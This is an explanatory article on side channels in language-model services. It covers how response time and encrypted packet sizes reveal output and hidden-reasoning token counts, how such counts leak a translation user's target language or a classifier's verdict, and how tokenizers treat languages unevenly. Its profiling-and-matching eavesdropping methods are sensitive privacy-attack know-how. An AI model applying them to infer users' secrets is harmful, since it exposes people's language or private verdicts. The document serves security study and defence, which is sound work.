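# What response length and thinking time reveal about requests to language models

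## What can an outsider see when someone uses a language model over an encrypted connection?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people use one through an app or web page that sends their request over the internet to a company's servers, which run the model and send back the answer. Encryption prevents someone who taps the connection from reading the request or the answer. That person can still see when the request left, when the answer began and ended, and roughly how many bytes went each way. Security researchers call these side channels, which are observable traces of a computation, such as its duration, that carry information about data that should stay secret.

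An outsider can see how long a response takes, which is unusually informative when the service is a language model. The model takes longer to give a longer answer, and the length depends on the question and on the conclusion the model reaches. A weather site, by contrast, takes about as long to deliver the forecast for one city as for another.

### From tokens to seconds

A model handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) splits the sentence "I have an itchy rash" into five tokens, one per word, while a rarer word such as "tokenize" can be split into "token" and "ize". Each model has its own tokenizer, the component that splits the text, and the major vendors do not keep theirs secret.

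The model generates its answer one token at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token, given the prompt and everything generated so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *DeltaServe* (2026), a paper on the software that runs models for many users at once, describes this as a series of discrete steps, each yielding one token for every request in progress.

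Every request passes through two phases. In the first, which engineers call prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, stores intermediate results for later use and produces the first token. In the second, decode, it generates the remaining tokens in sequence. Each phase has its own delay. Time to first token is the wait between sending the request and the first generated token, and it includes any queue at the server. Time per output token is the average interval between successive tokens after that. Together they give a good approximation of the whole:

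total time ≈ time to first token + (output token count × time per output token)

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the usual targets for a chat service as half a second to two seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each later one. At one second for the first token and 50 milliseconds for each later one, a 20-token answer takes about 2 seconds and a 400-token answer takes about 21. The wait for the first token is about half of the total time for the short answer, but less than a twentieth for the long one.

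Neither delay is fixed. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models the start-up delay as ax² + bx + c for a prompt of x tokens, and the decode time as y · (d + eB + fBx), where y is the number of output tokens and B is the number of requests the server handles together. Decode time is therefore proportional to y, but the time per token changes with the server's load and the prompt's length. Anyone who wants to estimate the number of output tokens from the decode time has to know the time per token at that moment, and only experiments can show how accurate the estimate can be.

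Real traffic follows the same pattern. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that one hosting platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026. Median duration rose in proportion to output length and hardly changed with input length, while time to first token grew mainly with input length. Most outputs were between ten and a thousand tokens long, so durations can vary widely. However, these are medians over a very large number of requests, and an eavesdropper sees individual requests, whose durations scatter around the median. Time to first token also makes up a larger share of the total when prompts are long and replies are short, as in coding work.

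Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) concluded in *Time Will Tell* that an outsider can roughly estimate the number of tokens in a response from how long it takes, if decoding takes up most of the total time and each token takes about the same time. Some services use shortcuts such as speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. These make response time less proportional to token count, but Zhang and colleagues expected the relation to remain roughly linear.

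### Streaming, hidden reasoning and hidden instructions

A service can stream an answer, sending the text in pieces as the model generates it, or wait for the last token and send everything at once. Streaming is why chat answers appear gradually on the screen. An observer can measure the timing of the pieces and the total duration of a streamed answer, but only the total duration of an unstreamed one. Unstreamed delivery is not rare, and its share of requests grew towards the end of the year on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied.

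Before answering, many current models also generate reasoning tokens, which the service usually hides from the user. The model generates them one after another, like any other tokens. They often far outnumber the tokens in the answer. *PowerSlider* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 100 times the answer's length, and OpenAI's guide for developers mentions anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on how complex the problem is. At 50 milliseconds each, 300 reasoning tokens add 15 seconds and 20,000 add almost 17 minutes. A request's output token count is the number of tokens the model generates for it, including these hidden ones.

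For a reasoning model, the wait before the first visible word covers the prefill and, in the simplest case, all of the reasoning, so even a one-word reply can take a minute to appear. Some of OpenAI's models, however, can produce visible text before a stretch of reasoning or between two stretches.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the application's developer places before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. It may specify a tone to keep, topics to refuse, and perhaps confidential business rules. The model processes these instructions along with the user's message, so they can change the length of both the answer and the deliberation.

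### What encryption leaves visible

Connections to these services normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), states that TLS "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". An appendix adds that TLS is vulnerable to analysis of packet lengths and timings, which is easiest when the set of possible messages is small, such as the fixed catalogue of a video server. Applications can add padding, dummy bytes that disguise the true length, but TLS does not require it.

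*Whisper Leak* (2025), by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or, states that the size of the encrypted data equals the size of the original data plus a constant. If one piece of an answer is four bytes longer than another, its encrypted form is also four bytes longer. Ciphers that work in fixed blocks round the size up, which makes this relation slightly less exact. The cryptography is not at fault, since it still hides the content as it should.

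The protocol has even less control over timing. In the example above, the model takes nearly all of the 21 seconds, and encrypting the reply takes a negligible part. Rescorla notes that a server's timing can be fully constant only if the application running on top of TLS also runs in constant time.

Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes to work out the number of characters in each token when a service streamed its tokens one by one. From that sequence of lengths, they reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. The total length or duration of an answer is a single number, which is far too little information to reconstruct sentences, but an observer can still measure the duration when a service pads its packets, groups its tokens or does not stream at all.

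### Who is in a position to look

The classic eavesdropper is a passive observer who records the timing and size of encrypted traffic but cannot read or change it. This could be an internet provider, a government agency or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) represents everything this observer sees as a list of packets, each with a time, a size and a direction.

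Such a list means little by itself, because a duration of 21 seconds is informative only to someone who has learned which requests take that long. Researchers therefore usually assume that the observer has some extra knowledge or access. Zhang and colleagues assume that the observer knows which task the application performs and can use it as an ordinary customer. The observer can then build a profile by sending requests whose answers are already known and recording the length or time of each response. Pouryousef and colleagues also assume that the observer can tell where one request stops and the next begins. These assumptions are reasonable for a specialised service such as a translation site, but less plausible for a general assistant that people use for everything, in several browser tabs at once.

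An ordinary user of a chat application is a different kind of outsider. Users already know their own questions and answers, so any secret they could learn belongs to someone else, typically the developer who wrote the system prompt. The user sees the text of the answer and notices the delay.

A user who can read the visible answer learns nothing more from its length, since they can already count its words or run a public tokenizer over it to count its tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest a case in which an eavesdropper on the network would learn something from the length. A system prompt contains a list of rules, and the model explains which of them a message has broken. More violations make for a longer explanation, so the eavesdropper could estimate how many there were from its length, while the user can simply count them in the text. The user can learn something extra only about the hidden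 reasoning. The total time, minus the start-up delay and the time for the visible tokens, is roughly the time the model spent on tokens that the user never saw.

Developers who call a model through its programming interface don't need to time responses, because the service reports token counts with each one. The sample response on OpenAI's help pages lists 13 input tokens, 7 output tokens and 20 in total. For some models, the service also reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, even though the reasoning text is hidden. A developer who wrote the system prompt learns nothing secret from these counts, but they are sensitive when the request contains another party's hidden text. They are also useful to anyone profiling a service who wants exact figures to compare with measured times.

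Some observers can run a program on the same computer as the language model. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an unprivileged program of this kind that sends the model nothing. The program timed its own operations on a separate graphics processor and used those timings to recover the output length of individual requests and infer whether the model had refused them. The model in these tests kept part of its work in the computer's main memory, and the paper does not claim that the method works better than simpler ways of watching for activity.

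### When a length gives a secret away

Zhang and colleagues test for a leak by asking whether changing the secret measurably shifts the distribution of output token counts. For example, a medical service might sort messages into "urgent" and "not urgent" and explain each verdict. If the explanations for both verdicts have the same distribution of lengths, an observer learns nothing from the length, even if it ranges from 50 tokens to 500. If the distributions differ, the length leaks information about the verdict. This can happen even when the average lengths are equal, if explanations for one verdict vary more in length than those for the other.

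A difference in average length can also be too small to help much. Suppose urgent explanations average 210 tokens and the others 200, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. The best possible guess from a single length is then right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on timing leaks in operating systems, describes mutual information as the average number of bits a receiver with unlimited computing power can learn about each secret input from the observed output. The formula is I(S;O) = H(S) − H(S|O), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret S before the observation O, and H(S|O) is the uncertainty that remains after it.

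Suppose half of all messages to the medical service are urgent, and that 80% of urgent messages get a long explanation while 80% of the others get a short one. Before seeing the length of an answer, the observer has one bit of uncertainty about whether the message is urgent. After a long answer, the probability that it is urgent is 80%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A short answer leaves the same amount. The mutual information is the difference, only 0.28 bits, even though the observer can guess correctly 80% of the time. It would be zero if the two kinds of message had identical distributions of answer lengths, and one bit if the lengths never overlapped. Repeated requests allow more accurate guesses when the secret stays the same, as a user's language does. If each of five independent observations is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

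If the secret affects the duration only through the token count, then by the same mathematics a measured time cannot carry more information about the secret than the exact count does. Network delay and server load can only reduce that information. What a developer can learn from the token count the service reports is therefore an upper limit on what an outsider can learn by timing the response.

Estimates of mutual information from limited data are rarely exactly zero, even when nothing leaks. *Time Protection* therefore shuffles the observed times among randomly chosen secrets to remove any real connection between them, then recalculates the estimate. It treats the original estimate as evidence of a leak only if it falls outside the 95% range for the no-leak case.

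Mutual information is an average, so it can make a leak look smaller than it is to the person affected. If one request in a thousand concerns a forbidden subject, the uncertainty about whether a given request does is only 0.011 bits, so even an observer who spots every such request gains at most 0.011 bits per request on average. *A Case for Maximal Leakage as a Side Channel Leakage Metric* (2020) argues for a different measure, based on how much an observation can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing right. In its test case, where an eavesdropper timed decryptions to guess a private key, mutual information was well below that measure.

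## How accurately does response time reveal the number of tokens?

An observer with a stopwatch can estimate the number of tokens in a response from the approximation for total time given earlier. In symbols:

T = t₀ + n × τ

T is the total response time, n is the output token count, τ is the time per output token and t₀ is the start-up delay, including the network trip. Solving for n gives:

n = (T − t₀) / τ

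Timing a response gives the observer only T. They have to learn t₀ and τ separately, usually by timing their own requests to the same service.

Suppose the server produces a token every 20 milliseconds after a start-up delay of half a second. An answer that takes 6.5 seconds then has 6 / 0.02 = 300 tokens. If the network adds 50 milliseconds, the estimate is 2.5 tokens too high, whatever the length of the answer. The error from misestimating τ, the time per token, grows with the length of the answer. An observer whose τ is off by 10% will miscount a 300-token answer by about 30 tokens and a 3,000-token answer by about 300. With these numbers the two errors are equal at 25 tokens, so for anything longer than a sentence or two, the error in τ matters more than the network delay.

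Averaging many similar requests reduces the error from network jitter much more than the error from a slow server. Random delays partly cancel, so over 25 requests the typical error from jitter falls to half a token, a fifth of what it is for a single request. But a server that runs 10% slow all afternoon shifts all 25 estimates in the same direction.

Queues can lengthen the start-up delay enough to make token estimates badly wrong. *SLO-Aware Scheduling for Large Language Model Inferences* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that requests can wait eight times as long as they take to run. At that extreme, the 300-token answer would take nearly a minute, and an observer who still assumed half a second of start-up would estimate about 2,900 tokens. Streaming removes most of this problem, because the observer can start timing when the first piece arrives and measure only the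 decode phase. If the service sends every token separately, the observer can just count the pieces.

### An idle server and a busy one

Zhang and colleagues first ran four open models under ideal conditions, on their own machine, which handled one request at a time. They calculated the Pearson correlation between generation time and the number of tokens. This correlation is 1 when all points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. It ranged from 0.987 for Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, to 1.000 for the translation model Tower. For GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet through OpenAI's programming interface, it was 0.370.

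At a correlation of 0.987, a straight-line estimate of length from response time has a typical error 84% smaller than always guessing the average length. At 0.370, the error is only 7% smaller. The correlation also depends on how widely the answers vary in length, since the same noise lowers it more when all the answers are about equally long. The 0.370 therefore describes one set of requests in late 2024, and other requests to the same service could give a different correlation.

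Most of the noise came from the server. With outliers excluded, GPT-4o's time per token varied more than twofold, while network delay varied by about 30%. In the example above, an observer who was wrong about τ by a factor of two would estimate a 300-token answer at 150 or 600 tokens. A 30% change in a 50-millisecond network delay would shift the estimate by less than one token.

Distance alone barely affected the precision of an attack that identifies the language of a translation. Zhang and colleagues put the client in Ohio and their own server in Oregon, estimated the network delay with a ping (a minimal message that the other machine returns at once), and subtracted it from the measured times. For each model, the attack's average precision with times was within 1.5 percentage points of its average with exact token counts. This server, too, handled one request at a time.

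For GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues tried a remedy they call concurrent profiling. The observer sends their own request every minute and records its time to first token and time per output token. The observer then uses the medians of the five most recent readings as t₀ and τ for any response they intercept in the same few minutes. Zhang and colleagues sent these probes from the same city as the simulated victim but from a different network, so the method does not require access to the victim's connection.

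The researchers judged concurrent profiling by how often it let them infer GPT-4o's verdict in a classification task, and compared it with two simpler methods. One treated the raw response time as proportional to the token count, and the other corrected the response time using averages from earlier days. Over five days, concurrent profiling had the highest average success rate. Its advantage reached six percentage points on the fifth day, but the simpler methods did about as well when load was steady. The attack succeeded roughly three times in four, compared with one in two for blind guessing, so response times were still informative despite a weak overall correlation.

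Probing also has limits. A five-minute median does not reveal a twenty-second burst of traffic, and a probe is informative only if it reaches machines about as busy as those serving the victim. An observer who only needs to match a response to a profile can compare response times directly, without converting them to tokens, but this also works only if the server ran at a similar speed both times.

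### What changes the time per token

Commercial servers usually process many requests together in a batch. Each step generates one token for every request in the batch, so the duration of a step is the time per token for all of them. That duration depends on how many requests are in the batch and how much text they contain, because the processor has to load stored intermediate results for all of that text. One customer's very long document can therefore slow down responses to other customers.

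Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LLMVisor* on three open models with 128 to 2,048 requests in progress. They first predicted the duration of each decode step from token counts alone. On average across nine combinations of model and hardware, 90% of these predictions were within 21% of the true duration and 99% were within 44%. When they added batch size and context length (the amount of text each request carries), the margins shrank to 6% and 10%.

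Jin and colleagues designed their formula for the server's operator, who knows the batch size. An outsider sees only how the batch size affects the probes. The percentages Jin and colleagues report also apply to single steps. Over a few hundred steps, the fast and slow steps partly cancel out, but the effect of a heavy load that lasts for the whole answer does not cancel at all.

Even with a constant load, τ rises slightly as an answer gets longer. Huang and colleagues model it, for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, as

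τ = αbl + βb + γl + δ

where b is the batch size, l is the length of the prompt plus the answer so far, and the Greek letters are constants fitted to measurements. Each new token increases l by one, so total time curves gently upward instead of following a straight line. Suppose every token of the answer so far adds 2 microseconds to a 20-millisecond step. A 1,000-token answer then takes about 21 seconds instead of 20, and an observer who assumes a constant τ will overcount by 5%. Calibrating on answers of similar length removes most of this error. The near-perfect correlations on Zhang and colleagues' own machine suggest that it is small compared with the effect of other people's traffic.

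New requests also make the time between tokens less regular. In some systems, decoding stalls whenever the server processes a new request's prompt. Others split long prompts into chunks and process each chunk alongside the decode steps of existing requests, which avoids the stall but still adds work to those steps.

Response time also depends on when the server releases an answer. With static batching, an older method, the server finishes every request in a batch before starting the next batch. If it also returns the answers together, a short answer takes as long as the longest one in its batch. Continuous batching lets finished requests leave and new ones join at any step, so Zhang and colleagues expected response time to remain linked to token count. They could not test this because their servers used a batch size of one.

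Speculative decoding makes the time per token, τ, depend on how predictable the text is, because each correct guess yields an extra token in the same step. Suppose each step takes 30 milliseconds. If the text is easy to predict and a step yields three tokens on average, τ is 10 milliseconds. If the text is harder to predict and a step yields only one and a half, τ is 20 milliseconds. On the same server under the same load, a 300-token answer would take three seconds in the first case and six in the second. Probes can correct for this only if their answers are about as predictable as the victim's.

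Zhang and colleagues suggest speculative decoding as one possible cause of GPT-4o's weak correlation, but they did not test this. They also cite earlier work in which speculative decoding itself leaked information, because the pattern of its correct and incorrect guesses was visible in packet sizes and helped identify users' prompts.

### Timing the hidden reasoning

When a model does all of its reasoning before it answers, an observer can apply the same method to the wait before the first visible token. If W is that wait and R is the number of reasoning tokens, then:

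R = (W − t₀) / τ

At 20 milliseconds per token and half a second of start-up, a wait of 60.5 seconds means 3,000 reasoning tokens. Misjudging the start-up delay by half a second would change the estimate by only 25 tokens, or less than 1%, and network jitter is negligible at this scale. For a long deliberation, the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on how well the observer knows the server's speed.

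Some requests break this pattern. OpenAI recommends asking the model for a short preamble if an application needs visible text sooner. The main deliberation then appears as a gap after the preamble. Models can also reason between calls to tools such as a search engine, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes for its Claude models. Such a gap may include the time the tool took, which is unrelated to the number of tokens.

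GPT-4o is now several generations old, and public measurements of its successors are scarce. Ben_B (2026), a developer who runs chess games between language models, posted one set in the OpenAI forum thread *Gpt-5.6*, after timing 715 requests to GPT-5.6 models, each for a single chess move. The visible answer was about four tokens long, so nearly all of the response time was spent on reasoning. The models generated between 60 and 92 reasoning tokens per second, and the correlation between duration and the reported number of reasoning tokens was 0.92.

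At those speeds, a 100-second wait corresponds to 6,000 to 9,200 reasoning tokens. An observer who knew only this range and guessed the middle, 7,600, could overestimate the true count by up to 27% or underestimate it by up to 17%. Such an estimate can distinguish short reasoning from long reasoning, but not 7,000 tokens from 7,500.

The correlation is much higher than the one for GPT-4o, but the two are not directly comparable. The chess requests used from 11 to 21,064 reasoning tokens, and such a wide range produces a high correlation even when the timing is noisy. One customer also collected all the data, using one kind of prompt and timing the requests directly rather than eavesdropping on someone else's traffic. The data show that response time still tracked token count on a commercial reasoning service in July 2026, at least for this workload.

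### Where a reasoning count appears directly

Developers can find the number of reasoning tokens, or something close to it, in several parts of a response:

- **Usage fields.** A sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens. Anthropic reports the equivalent number as "thinking_tokens", and in a streamed response it arrives only at the end. Google's *Understand and count tokens* calls it "total_thought_tokens".
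- **Subtraction.** A service may omit the field and still give the number away. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user shows a response with 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The remaining 142 are presumably reasoning.
- **The encrypted reasoning block.** Some interfaces give the application an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which it returns with the next request so that the model can continue from there. OpenAI does this when it does not store the conversation, and Anthropic puts the copy in a field called "signature". In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green notes that the block grows and shrinks with the amount of thinking, a signal that also appears in the token count and the response time.
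- **The number of reasoning items.** GPT-5.6 returns its reasoning in separate items of roughly 512 tokens each. For 80% of the requests that Ben_B examined, the number of items was exactly the reasoning count divided by 512 and rounded up.

All of this travels inside the encrypted connection, so a passive observer cannot read it. But the encrypted block makes the response larger, so someone watching the link between an application's server and the model provider could see a size that grows with the amount of reasoning, as well as the delay. An ordinary user of a chat application normally sees none of these fields and has to rely on response time.

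### Are the reported counts exact?

Anyone who calibrates response times against reported token counts needs to know how precise those counts are. OpenAI tells developers that the usage field contains the "exact number" of reasoning tokens and does not mention rounding, but some counts for its older models look rounded to multiples of 64. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, two users report 192 reasoning tokens (3 × 64) for quite different prompts, a greeting and a short poem. The count in *Am I begin overcharged for o1-mini?* is 1,856 (29 × 64).

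Only one whole number in 64 is a multiple of 64, so it is probably not a coincidence that all three counts are. But *How to correct compute the cost of an o1 model API call?* gives 2,241 for o1-preview, another early model, and the count for o4-mini was 1,100 when it reached a limit of 1,100 tokens. Neither is a multiple of 64. We can't tell from a handful of forum posts whether OpenAI rounded the counts for some models. If it did, the effect was small. At 20 milliseconds per token, 64 tokens take 1.3 seconds, which matters when a model thinks briefly but hardly matters when it thinks for minutes. The GPT-5.6 counts in Ben_B's logs include 11, 13 and 21,064, so at least that model's counts are not all multiples of 64.

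In its guide to counting tokens, OpenAI explains that the reported output includes invisible tokens that mark the structure of a message, and that their number varies with the model and the type of response. In the greeting example, the text "Hello, world!" is four tokens long, but 22 output tokens remain after subtracting the reasoning tokens. An observer who calibrates on visible words alone will therefore underestimate the number of tokens the model generated.

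Reported totals can also be wrong. For one chess move by GPT-5.6, the usage data showed 466,818 output tokens but only 21,064 reasoning tokens, and the answer had four characters. The request took 226 seconds. The larger figure would require about 2,000 tokens per second, while the smaller one implies about 93, close to the speed of the other requests. The user Ben_B concluded that the service was adding the running total of reasoning tokens again after every reasoning item, and was billing for the result. A second user's test supports this. That request stopped at its limit of 16,384 tokens, and its usage data showed exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens but 273,250 output tokens. OpenAI's staff passed the case to a specialist team and did not confirm the cause in the thread. For these models, the reasoning token count is better for calibration than the output token count.

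Customers have few other ways to check such numbers. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest provider could defeat all three of the token auditing methods it examined, in one case by inflating hidden reasoning more than fifteenfold without detection. Response time offers a rough independent check. It revealed a twentyfold discrepancy in the chess data, but it would probably miss a 20% overcharge because server speed varies so much. A dishonest provider could also delay its responses to match the bill.

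## How does the length of an answer give away its language or its verdict?

Zhang and colleagues showed that the length of an answer can reveal which language a user wants from a translation application. It can also reveal the verdict of an application that sorts messages into two classes and explains each decision. A language preference can be sensitive because it correlates with nationality and ethnicity, and European data protection law covers information that can identify a person even indirectly.

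### Why some languages take more tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, finds the two adjacent tokens that occur together most often in the training text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token. The developer repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,000 for GPT-4o. Frequent sequences become single tokens, and the training text is mostly English, so a common English word usually takes one token, while a word from a language with little training text breaks into syllables, letters or even single bytes.

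Two tokenizers can split the same word into very different numbers of tokens. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, examined the 16-letter Ukrainian word for "responsibility". The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2 splits it into four tokens that roughly match its meaningful parts, while that of Qwen3, a Chinese model, splits it into nine.

A tokenizer's vocabulary has limited space, so adding tokens for one language leaves fewer for others. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, trained a series of tokenizers on French and English parliamentary proceedings, each with 50,000 tokens, and varied only the share of French in the training text. With no French, French text took about 1.8 times as many tokens as English text with the same content. With 25% French, it took 1.17 times as many. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only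 another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A larger vocabulary eases this tradeoff. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a design that uses fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer on 161 of 204 languages at the same vocabulary size, and on 203 with a vocabulary of 524,288 tokens.

Training data explains only part of the difference between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) compared tokenizers with the same amount of training data, the same vocabulary size and the same training procedure, and found that compression still varied widely across languages. One factor is how many spaces a language uses to express the same information. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging, so they have fewer chances to merge in a language with many short words.

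Translations also differ in length before tokenization. In Serval's news articles, the French versions had 18% more characters than the English ones, and OpenAI's current tokenizer used 15% more tokens per character for French. Together, these differences gave the French versions 1.36 times as many tokens as the English ones.

### Bytes per token and bytes per byte

A user's translations can be of any length, so the raw token count says little about the language. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two ratios that don't depend on how much text the user sends:

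token density = output bytes / output tokens

byte ratio = output bytes / input bytes

The observer can see the size of an answer in bytes because encryption preserves it. That size also depends on the script, which gives a clue to the language. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the internet, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for a Korean syllable, a Chinese character or a letter in Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

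OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) gives one sentence in 20 languages with its token count in each. The sentence is a greeting in which GPT-4o introduces itself as a new type of language model. Suppose a user has the English version and asks for it in another language. The bytes below are simply the length of each sentence in UTF-8:

| Language | Bytes | Tokens | Token density | Byte ratio to English |
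|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (the input) | 82 | 24 | 3.42 | |
| Spanish | 89 | 26 | 3.42 | 1.09 |
| Portuguese | 92 | 27 | 3.41 | 1.12 |
| French | 113 | 28 | 4.04 | 1.38 |
| Korean | 125 | 27 | 4.63 | 1.52 |

At 20 milliseconds per token, the Spanish answer takes 0.52 seconds to generate and the Korean one 0.54, a difference that network jitter would hide. But the Korean answer is 40% longer in bytes, so the two differ widely on both ratios. Spanish and Portuguese are nearly the same on both, so no observer could reliably tell them apart from this one sentence.

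The observer can use density without exact token counts. If every token takes about the same time to generate, output bytes per second of generation time are proportional to output bytes per token. In the example, Spanish arrives at 171 bytes per second and Korean at 231. The observer can compare those speeds directly with speeds from their own requests. Unlike the byte ratio, these speeds depend on how busy the server is.

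### Profiling and matching

The observer begins by building a profile of each language. Zhang and colleagues had the translation model translate the same 1,000 sentences into each target language, then calculated the density and the byte ratio of each answer. When the two values are plotted against each other, the answers in one language form a cloud of points. The researchers described each cloud with a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution that combines several bell-shaped clusters.

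Next, the observer watches a user who translates repeatedly between the same two languages. Zhang and colleagues gave the observer between 1 and 50 requests. The observer fits a separate Gaussian mixture to the smaller cloud of points from these requests and guesses the language whose profile is closest to that mixture.

"Closest" here means the smallest Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. For distributions p and q it is

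D = −ln ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx

Two identical distributions have a distance of zero, and the distance grows without limit as the overlap shrinks. For two bell curves of equal width, the distance is one eighth of the square of the gap between their centres, measured in standard deviations. A gap of half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.03, and a gap of four gives 2. Because the measure compares whole distributions, two languages with the same average density can still differ if one varies more from sentence to sentence.

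### Which languages the attack could tell apart

Zhang and colleagues tested three translation models: Tower, which is based on Meta's Llama 2 and keeps its vocabulary, and two models with vocabularies designed for many languages, M2M100 and MBart50. They translated sentences from Flores, a collection in which professional translators have rendered the same sentences into many languages, and kept the test sentences separate from the profiling ones. The table shows the attack's precision (the share of its guesses that were right, in percent) when the source language was English and the observer had response times for 50 requests:

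| Target language | Tower | M2M100 | MBart50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Russian | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hindi | not supported | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Arabic | not supported | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Japanese | not supported | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Korean | 100.0 | 60.4 | 77.6 |
| French | 90.7 | 83.4 | 100.0 |
| Dutch | 97.0 | 45.4 | 87.7 |
| Portuguese | 72.8 | 75.3 | 34.0 |
| Italian | 73.4 | 38.7 | 50.3 |
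| German | 63.1 | 44.0 | 58.8 |
| Spanish | 51.8 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| **Average** | **83.2** | **75.8** | **81.3** |

These averages are well above chance, which is 11% for nine languages and 8% for twelve, but they depend heavily on the choice of languages. The six languages written in the Latin alphabet average only 75% on Tower, 58% on M2M100 and 66% on MBart50. An observer can much more easily tell whether someone is translating into Russian or Dutch than whether they are translating into Spanish or Italian.

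The attack had the most trouble with Romance languages, sometimes mistaking one for another. These languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar, and tokenizers split them into similar numbers of tokens per word. Across six recent tokenizers, Ovcharov found averages of 1.46 tokens per word for Spanish, 1.52 for French, 1.53 for Portuguese and 1.67 for Italian, compared with 2.25 for Polish and 2.99 for Finnish. French is easier to identify than the other Romance languages on all three models, probably because French text is longer, as in the example sentence. German was also hard to identify, and on M2M100 it was the only language for which timing did much worse than exact token counts, by 14 points.

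On Tower, with exact token counts, average precision rose from 48.0% with a single request to 66.3% with 10, 76.5% with 30 and 82.5% with 50. Even with one sentence, the observer does more than four times as well as a blind guess. But the higher figures apply to people who use a translation service regularly and whose requests the observer can link together.

The source language also affects how hard it is to identify the target language. On Tower, average precision was 92.0% when users translated from French and 93.3% from Spanish, but only 77.7% from Russian. This is probably because translating from French or Spanish rules out that language as the target, leaving three Romance languages to confuse instead of four. All four remain possible when the source is Russian, and precision for Spanish fell to 36.7%.

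Profiles made from one kind of text also worked on another. When Zhang and colleagues profiled Tower on Flores but tested it on European Parliament proceedings, precision was 79.1%, about three points lower than on Flores.

### How much of this is timing?

Every result so far used the sizes of the request and the response as well as the time. To measure each ratio's contribution, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on Tower with one ratio at a time. Token density alone gave a precision of about 70%, as did the byte ratio alone, which uses neither timing nor a token count. The two together gave 82.5%.

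On this model, the time adds roughly 12 percentage points to what the sizes already reveal. Hiding the duration perfectly but leaving the sizes visible would still leak the language most of the time, at least over fifty requests. These tests don't cover an observer who has the duration but not the size of the response, since token density also contains the output bytes.

A third ratio would cover that case. Dividing the token count by the input bytes gives a number that depends only on the request's size and the response's duration:

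output tokens / input bytes = byte ratio / token density

In the example, the ratio is 26/82 = 0.32 for Spanish and 27/82 = 0.33 for Korean. The clear differences in bytes almost disappear because Korean text has more bytes but also more bytes per token. How much this ratio reveals depends on how evenly the tokenizer treats different languages.

Zhang and colleagues argue that token density could also reveal a user's language in tasks other than translation, where there is no source text to compare with. The 70% figure for density alone only partly supports this, because it comes from translated sentences of ordinary prose. Everyday answers from an assistant also contain code, tables, numbers and names, which would make any language's token density less distinctive.

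### Have newer tokenizers closed the gap?

Newer tokenizers treat languages far more evenly than those of 2023, though with large exceptions. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for 2,009 sentences in English and in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. Hindi took 4.78 times as many tokens as English for the same content with GPT-4's tokenizer, but only 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's, which OpenAI also uses for GPT-5. The median ratio over all 25 fell from 4.98 to 1.82. Odia, however, still takes 5.01 times as many tokens as English, and the ratio for Santali in its own Ol Chiki script rose slightly, from 12.76 to 13.72.

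The size of the gap now depends mostly on the vendor. Across six tokenizers, Serval found that Hindi took between 1.34 times (Google's Gemma 3) and 4.56 times (Qwen3) as many tokens as English. Khmer ranged from 2.43 times on Gemma 3 to 14.32 times on the tokenizer of the French company Mistral. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual models, reports similar figures. No script took more than 3.4 times as many tokens as English on Google's tokenizer, while Khmer took about 13 times as many on Mistral's. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found improvements for several languages in the newer Qwen3.5, although languages in non-Latin scripts still needed more tokens.

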